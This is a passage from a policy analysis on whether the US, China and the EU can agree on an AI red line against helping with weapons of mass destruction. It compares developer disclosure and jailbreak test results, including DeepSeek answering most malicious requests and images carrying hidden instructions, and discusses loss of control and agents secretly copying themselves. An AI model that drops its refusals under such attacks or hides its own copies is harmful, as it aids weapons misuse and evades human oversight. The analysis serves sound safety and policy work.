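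Leading Chinese developers disclose much less about biology. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed their grades mostly to Chinese regulation, not the companies' own initiative. That regulation leaves a gap on biology because, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*, the filing process for public chatbots, which 238 systems went through that year, tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The known safeguards that companies have added themselves are general or concern other dangers. Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot AI had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi model.

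Mistral's position is odder because it works under the strictest law. It signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, which commits it to assessing CBRN risks in the most capable models. Yet by mid-2026 it had no full public framework, and the index's reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it. Mistral may have sent the Commission a document that outsiders cannot read, or it may consider its models too small for these duties, and the Commission has had the power to check since August 2026.

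### What outside tests found

A model is dangerous if it has enough knowledge to help with a weapon of mass destruction and does not refuse. Governments have published more about models' knowledge than about their refusals. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute, describes the same lead over PhD-level experts that the London scientists described, in chemistry as well as biology. The institute's testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though the safeguards were improving unevenly. The report's charts follow the best model available at each date, so they do not compare countries.

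The most direct comparison of American and Chinese refusals comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

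The gap is too large to dismiss, but the requests covered malicious uses in general, not just weapons. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, bypassing any filter on DeepSeek's website, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of GPT-5 or Opus 4. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

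An earlier private test had a similar result. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, which blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 13 of the 50 (26 percent). Cisco sells security products, and 50 prompts is a small sample, but a model that reliably refused would not have failed every time.

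Even the American figure is poor for a red line, which has to hold against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one answer 57 percent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly estimates that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. A company that runs its own service can at least notice repeated attempts and close the account.

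CAISI examined a newer Chinese model in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers the model's capability and cost, but not its refusals or weapons knowledge, which matter most here. It puts this open-weight model about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5. The gap was smaller in science, where V4 Pro answered 90 percent of a set of graduate-level questions correctly, against 96 percent for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as capable enough in biology to need its strongest safeguards for released models. CAISI's benchmarks cannot show whether V4 Pro's general level carries over to biology, but if it does, people can now download a model that OpenAI's own rules would have barred it from releasing without such safeguards.

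Beijing-based Concordia AI runs the broadest comparison that includes both American and Chinese developers. Its monitoring platform gives models from 15 developers a risk index in each of four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest index for any model had risen over the previous year by 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Since they are among the most capable models, safeguards must account for much of their low scores. The highest index tracks the riskiest model, which suits a danger where one unguarded model is enough, but it does not show how much further a novice would get with a model's help.

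In May 2026 Concordia AI reported, based on later results from the platform, that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stopped improving. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The August update came with a new version of the platform, so a change of method may account for some of the rise.

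Chinese state bodies also test models, but the results tell outsiders little about individual companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low and one as controllable, but anonymised most of the results. CAICT was testing coding models for cyber misuse, so the ratings don't measure biological risk. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. Some of its members do, and they check whether models would advise on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

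Europe's models have had the least scrutiny. In 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security services, tested two Mistral models that accept images as well as text. Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* reports that the two models were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to produce dangerous CBRN information, because the testers had hidden instructions in image files. The multiple is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since a fortyfold difference could mean 4 percent against 0.1 percent or 80 percent against 2 percent. The EU does not seem to have published any comparable test.

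None of these tests measures whether a person could do more in a laboratory. The best evidence on that comes from a randomized trial that Hong and co-authors published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let one group use AI models while the other had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent in the internet group, or four people against five. A trial this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and their successors are considerably more capable. The result is compatible with the London scientists' view that models of that period helped non-experts with some laboratory steps, since help with one step is not enough to complete the whole sequence.

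### Aim, resources or disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies show a clear regional pattern in the two categories closest to weapons assistance. The overall grades, which also cover privacy, whistleblowing and military use, support the institute's argument that poor safety is a global problem and not a regional one, because the three failing companies are xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

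| Company | Home | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | US | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai | China | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | EU | F | F | F |

Every American company scores above every Chinese and European one in both categories. Seven outside experts gave the grades, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who both backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That position might make its grades harsh, but it is unlikely to have favoured American companies.

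Lack of money is a weak explanation for the gap. A smaller developer may not be able to afford a laboratory trial of uplift, but writing down a threshold costs very little. Magic, a small American start-up, has published one, while Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, has not.

Disclosure explains more of the difference. Reviewers worked largely from public documents and a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, so a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing would get a poor grade. American companies also share more with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body led by American developers, puts CBRN information first among the three areas its report on safeguards covers. Future of Life Institute (2025) records that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the forum to exchange information on CBRN and cyber threats, though how they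 do so is unclear. But DeepSeek's models did refuse less, at least in 2025, since differences in disclosure cannot account for the 94 percent in CAISI's test or for R1's failure on all 50 prompts.

The remaining difference is in priorities. Chinese researchers evidently share the aim of keeping AI from helping with these weapons. By the time Brian Tse of Concordia AI spoke to ministers in Seoul in 2024, Chinese academic laboratories were already testing AI for dangerous uses of chemistry and biology, and he asked for the international scientific report to cover chemistry too. But Chinese companies answer to regulators who test mainly for political and social content, and they have concentrated on that. Mistral's leaders doubt the danger, and the company has also given weapons risks low priority, even though European law has a weapons clause. In the United States, companies set their own thresholds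 before there was any law, and they are now loosening the promises attached to them.

An agreement between governments gains little from safeguards that a developer keeps quiet about, because in the weakest-link game each country needs confidence in the other's safeguards. CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work on disclosure and verification tests with the companies behind the Chinese commitments, and it has since launched a new round of evaluations for 2026. If that round covered biology and CAICT published the results by company, Washington and Brussels would have their first official Chinese evidence on whether the leading Chinese models refuse to help with biological weapons.

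## Other candidate red lines, and what a weapons-only line leaves out

The claim that rival powers agree more on weapons assistance than on any other AI limit can be judged only by comparing it with other proposed limits. Four others recur in official and expert texts: human control of nuclear weapons and major military decisions, limits on AI help with cyberattacks, limits on systems that escape human control or copy themselves, and the reporting of AI incidents between governments. The table applies the four tests to these and to weapons assistance.

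| Test | Weapons assistance | Nuclear and major military decisions | Help with cyberattacks | Escape from control, self-copying | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common text | US, China and EU: "biotechnology" at Bletchley | US and China: nuclear use, 2024; wider military version in American accounts only | US, China and EU: "cybersecurity" at Bletchley | US, China and EU: a mention of control problems at Bletchley | US and China, 2026 |
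| Threshold | Partial, in company rules and Californian law | Fairly clear for a launch; "major" operations undefined | Partial, in company rules and Californian law | Partial, in company rules and Californian law | No published definition of an incident |
| Duty | EU law; disclosure in California | Nothing new | EU law; disclosure in California | EU law; disclosure in California | Set up a channel and hold talks |
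| Check | European Commission | None | European Commission | European Commission | Each side can see whether the other uses it |

Washington and Beijing have both published a text on nuclear control and another on incidents, but none on AI help with weapons, so weapons assistance is not the candidate red line with the most agreement. Cyberattacks and loss of control score almost the same as weapons assistance, because documents that cover one of these dangers usually cover the other two, as the EU's code of practice and California's law do.

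A red line on weapons assistance has much more existing law behind it than the other candidates do. Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to deny these weapons to non-state actors, and no comparable resolution covers cyberattacks or self-copying software. Governments also still endorse the ban on biological weapons with little argument. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted 72 disarmament texts, which required nearly 200 separate votes. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* records that a new resolution on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention passed without a vote.

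A text on the Chemical Weapons Convention met more opposition at the same session, passing by 161 votes to 9, with Russia and China among those against. It condemned the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Rivals agreed about these weapons until they had to vote on an accusation of use, and enforcing a limit on AI help would sooner or later require accusing some company or government of a breach.

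### Human control of nuclear weapons

The statement on human control of nuclear use that Biden and Xi both endorsed in 2024 is the best example of a red line that is easier to define than one on weapons help. Its threshold needs no technical annex, because either a person or a machine decides to launch. A commander with four minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is a doubtful case, but "human control" is still much clearer than "meaningful" help with a pathogen.

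Support is weaker outside that one bilateral statement. When the General Assembly demanded human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the abstainers. The demand was modest. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that supported the resolution, acknowledges in its *First Committee Monitor* that the wording does not necessarily keep AI out of these systems.

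The 2024 statement binds only states' own conduct, so it shows little about whether the two governments could jointly restrain private companies. Advocates of the weapons line can fairly point this out, but it does not show that their line has the most agreement overall. The weapons line could still be the limit on outsiders with the most agreement, which is a narrower claim than its advocates usually make.

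There is much less agreement on other military decisions than on nuclear launches. Bessent reported in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how this would work. If an officer approved the launch of 500 drones that then chose 500 targets by themselves, the operation would meet Bessent's description even though machines made every decision to kill. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

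Both armed forces are also moving towards more autonomy. Liao thinks the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human accountability in American weapons systems have not passed.

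Europe differs from both the United States and China on military AI. At a summit on the subject in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a declaration on human responsibility and clear chains of command, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ, Trung Quốc không ký tuyên bố chung*, a Vietnamese report based on Reuters. France, Germany and the Netherlands signed, and the United States and China did not. In October 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later a week of UN talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had supported regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed it. The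 talks were held under a convention that works by consensus, so the majority could not overrule them.

### Cyberattacks, runaway systems and incidents

A shared limit on AI help with cyberattacks is harder to reach mainly because states use the same tools. Intelligence services break into foreign networks in peacetime, and few governments would give that up. The same skill is also used every day for defense, since a model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner fix it as well as help an attacker exploit it.

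Limiting a red line on cyberattacks to non-state actors, as the weapons line does, would help less than it seems to, because governments sometimes work through contractors or tolerate criminal groups whose targets suit them. If a private firm hacked a foreign power grid on a ministry's instructions, the victim would call it a state attack, while the ministry could blame unknown criminals. The problem is smaller for biological weapons, which governments rarely hire private firms to make.

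Recent events have made each government more suspicious of the other's models. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of US-Chinese talks on AI risk to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. Anthropic instead gave access to a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, to help them strengthen their defences. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. In August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic's Claude of covert monitoring, according to Bloomberg's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. Bessent has blamed Chinese models for cyberattacks.

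The shared interest is still strong. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, think a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would hurt the world economy about as much as the Covid pandemic did. The issue of cyberattacks brought the two governments back to talks. They agree that the danger is urgent, perhaps more than they do for biology, but they are further than they are on biology from a limit that both could keep.

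Loss of control looks easier to agree on in principle, because a system that nobody commands is no use to any government. Xi called for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, and no published account of those meetings has him mentioning biological weapons. Judging by his public statements, human control is the limit he cares about most, although the phrase could refer to drones, runaway software or the state's authority over its technology companies.

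A threshold for this limit would also cause trouble, because it would depend on permission and concealment, which are difficult to test for. An agent that starts ten copies of itself to divide up a job is useful if its user approved, but alarming if it hid the copies. Limits on autonomy would also slow down products that companies in both countries want to sell. VOA reported that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an American Democrat, responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Trump administration rejects any such measure.

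Incident reporting scores best on the four tests, but it is not strictly a red line. The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September lets them contact each other after something has gone wrong, but it forbids nothing. The two governments also agreed at that summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Across the five candidates, agreement is strongest where the governments have to change least. They accepted a telephone line and a promise about launch orders that neither planned to break. A limit on weapons assistance would require more change because it would apply to companies, and a limit on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons would require more still.

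### Governments' own programmes

A red line that covers only non-state actors leaves out AI help to governments that build weapons of mass destruction. The practical argument for this omission is that international conventions already ban biological and chemical weapons programmes, and that the nuclear powers will not accept new limits on their arsenals in an AI agreement. In a UN committee vote in October 2026, China and Russia opposed a Japanese resolution in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons, and the United States and France abstained (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*). The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen in November set no date for their promised nuclear talks, and Putin remarked that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

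Excluding governments makes the red line easier for states to agree to but less effective against terrorists, because staff at state laboratories can steal or defect. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A government model trained on pathogen research would be an attractive target for theft, and the red line would not require the government to guard it.

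Fear of a rival's programme is a separate problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) suggests that perception, more than capability, may drive the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons. For example, if Beijing believed that American laboratories were designing pathogens with AI, it might expand its own research even if it was wrong, and a promise to keep AI from helping terrorists would not reassure it.

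### Open-weight release

Open-weight release is the most damaging omission, because a limit that exempts open-weight models covers only people who use a company's own service. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. If open-weight models stay about that far behind, dangerous help that the leading companies withhold would be freely available within a year.

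The two governments' policies are closer than this dispute suggests. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the Biden administration's July 2024 report recommended against restricting open models, and that Trump's action plan says they have "geostrategic value". Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). The main difference is between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed, so a common rule on open models would burden Chinese firms far more.

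This is the main argument for leaving the subject out, because Beijing might end the talks over it. MacCarthy and Schonander would still have the two sides work together on making open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem. They also cite an evaluation in which the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Better refusals help with casual misuse but do little against a user who retrains the model to stop refusing, so technical cooperation postpones the question of release.

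### Specialised biology models

Most proposals address the case of a terrorist chatting with a general model. Some biological models instead take a protein or genetic sequence as input and produce a new one, so the idea of refusing a dangerous question hardly applies to them. These models have no conversation that would indicate the user's intent, and a sequence that alters how a virus binds to cells could be part of a vaccine project.

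There are decent reasons to deal with these biology models separately. University groups build many of them, they speed up useful research, and they mostly help people who already have laboratory training, whereas the political case for the red line rests on the fear that AI will help novices. But training a dangerous biology model can take far less computing power than training a frontier model, so many more institutions could afford to do it. A red line designed for a dozen large companies would miss them. Screening DNA orders might catch what their models produce, but the proposal would then regulate laboratories as much as AI.

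### Who decides what counts as uplift

If a text lets each government measure uplift for itself, everyone can sign it, but each government can also design the test to get the answer it wants. Suppose that 5 percent of novices complete a harmless laboratory task without AI, and that the powers agree to forbid any model that raises this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase, an ordinary trial needs about 430 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part in the randomized trial of February 2026. A government that wanted to clear its national champion could run a trial with 50 people in each group, find no significant difference and report the result truthfully.

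An outside referee would help, but the candidates are unpromising. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so Beijing is unlikely to accept its judgments. Chinese institutions publish too little for Washington to accept theirs. The United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and America's European allies voted for it, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a significant overreach and said that her government would not cede authority to bodies that might be influenced by regimes seeking "controlled surveillance societies", as AP (2026) reported. The panel could hardly rule on which American models are too dangerous to sell when the United States rejects it even as a source of information.

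### How anyone would check

People who would leave verification out of a first agreement say that inspections expose trade secrets and weapons knowledge, and that neither government would accept them. Trump made the American position fairly clear after the Washington summit, when he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", because, he said, the United States was leading by at least a year.

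Anyone can already test a model that is on public sale without asking permission, which makes models easier to examine than biological laboratories. A tester who wants to be 95 percent sure that a model helps in fewer than one attempt in 1,000 needs about 3,000 attempts in which it never helps, which is tedious but affordable. American officials can also download a Chinese open-weight model and test it on their own machines, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, but Chinese officials cannot do the same with a closed American model. By July, MacCarthy and Schonander report, Washington had lifted the export controls it placed on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. China would therefore be asked to trust the safeguards of the models it is least able to examine.

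This may be one more reason to begin by comparing test methods, which does not require access to anyone's model. Even that comparison has some use for the side with the better methods. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have presumably seen such statements, and may disclose less because of them.

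### Access for peaceful science

A limit strict enough to stop someone planning a poisoning will also block some biologists with legitimate questions. Suppose a model receives a million questions about biology in a week, and ten come from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 99 percent of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones would stop nearly all of the ten, but it would also refuse about 10,000 questions from honest users. These numbers are invented, but when attackers are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the refused questions are harmless.

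Negotiators may leave such exemptions to each country because universities, hospitals and drug companies differ between countries, and a list of approved researchers would take years to negotiate. The omission would matter most in countries that build no frontier models. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted only vetted researchers to have the most dangerous capabilities. If each country does its own vetting, a virologist in Nairobi would depend on the judgment of an American company or government agency, and the treatment of Mythos 5 shows how easily a security restriction can become one based on nationality. The Biological Weapons Convention protects peaceful research, and a text on AI without a similar promise would have trouble attracting support beyond the three powers.

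### States outside the three powers

Limiting the first agreement to the United States, China and the EU would make the bargaining faster, but it would leave out Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons. It would also leave out Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, where companies also train capable models.

Their governments want different things. The Daily Jagran describes India as preferring flexible rules that suit local needs to strict, uniform international ones. Russia prefers to talk about monopoly. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, made a similar complaint at the Security Council in September, saying that some major powers wanted to preserve their superiority through "digital hegemony" (in CNews's Russian rendering). North Korea voted against both of the General Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI.

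For weapons assistance, other states matter less as builders of models than as places where people can use them. If a group downloads a Chinese model and alters it in a third country, no rule requires that country's government to act, unless the government reads Resolution 1540 to cover software. The three powers could cover part of this gap by requiring their own developers to withhold dangerous models everywhere, but that would raise the question of open-weight release again.

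### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of an early weapons agreement expect it to make harder agreements easier to reach. The two governments would learn how to define a danger, test for it and tell each other the results, and each would have some evidence that the other keeps its promises. Critics expect governments to sign the easy agreement, announce progress and continue the AI race, military AI and surveillance as before.

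The nuclear precedent partly supports both sides of the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and presented identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention three years later, so an agreement to limit other countries' weapons seems to have led to one limiting their own. But their combined stockpile of nuclear warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

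The record on AI is shorter and just as mixed. Cooperation stalled after the Lima statement, but two years later Bessent reported a wider version covering major military operations. That looks like progress from an easy limit to a harder one. However, a different American president reached it, nobody has published the text, and Hegseth's autonomous command was already on its way. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which gives critics a clear example of an agreement that leaves the race alone.

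Talks on autonomous weapons are the strongest evidence that negotiations can continue in place of an agreement. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained after the Geneva conference that states had decided for the 14th year that talking was enough. Brazil's ambassador and activists also complained about the pace. But the talks stalled because the main military powers did not want the rules, not because governments had settled something easier first.

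Diplomacy on military AI has also advanced a little without a weapons agreement first. On 25 November 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing that supports stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. It also sets up bilateral consultations on arms control, disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation, according to United Daily News' *中荷外長會晤* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Xinhua. The Egyptian site El Balad (2026) reports that Huang Jing, of Shanghai International Studies University, considered the inclusion of military AI a very positive signal.

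The China-Netherlands statement counts against the simplest version of the first-step argument, since China and an EU member agreed directly on wording about military AI. It also counts against the fear that such subjects will disappear. But the two ministers named no weapon, no forbidden use and no duty, and the reports do not mention AI help with weapons of mass destruction. The Dutch had signed the February declaration, but China had declined to. In the same month as the statement, the Dutch government announced that it would expand the industrial base for defence and technology by 40 percent by 2030, partly by investing in autonomous systems. A Dutch signature commits no other EU member, and Beijing also wanted the meeting for other reasons, including the Dutch controls on exports of chip-making machines.

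Surveillance is a better example for the critics. The AI practices that EU law bans include social scoring by governments. American officials cite Chinese surveillance as an argument against UN governance, as Lovelace did, but they have not proposed a shared limit on it, and no joint US-Chinese publication addresses it. A red line on weapons assistance would not cause this omission, but it might make the omission easier for European leaders to accept, because they could report an AI agreement with both powers that leaves out practices their own law forbids.

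How much the substitute problem matters depends on what the weapons agreement might displace. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a binding deal on military AI within five years is 5 percent without the weapons agreement and 3 percent with it, because leaders would feel they had done enough. The weapons agreement would still be worth having if it had even a modest chance of keeping a dangerous model off the market. Someone who thought a deal on military AI was quite likely would reach a different answer, but little in the Geneva talks or the February summit supports that much optimism.

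A more serious risk is that a weak text on weapons would displace a strong one. Governments that had signed a sentence about terrorists could cite it as if it settled the subject whenever anyone asked for thresholds, tests or rules on open-weight release. The Seoul ministers' paragraph on weapons did not lead to the thresholds they had planned.

People who favour early talks disagree about whether to start with red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and technical experts to share methods for assessing a short list of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and unreliable systems. They would consider red lines only after a minimum of trust has returned, and they say the parties should not aim even at shared norms. Paul Triolo would have the dialogue define red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and misuse by non-state actors from the outset, as part of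 a mechanism for managing crises. They disagree about whether a promise creates trust or needs it first. In the weakest-link game a promise can create trust, because a government that believes the other side's promise has no reason to cheat. Where a government gains by cheating, as it might with cyberattacks, a promise without verification gives the other side no new reason to believe it.
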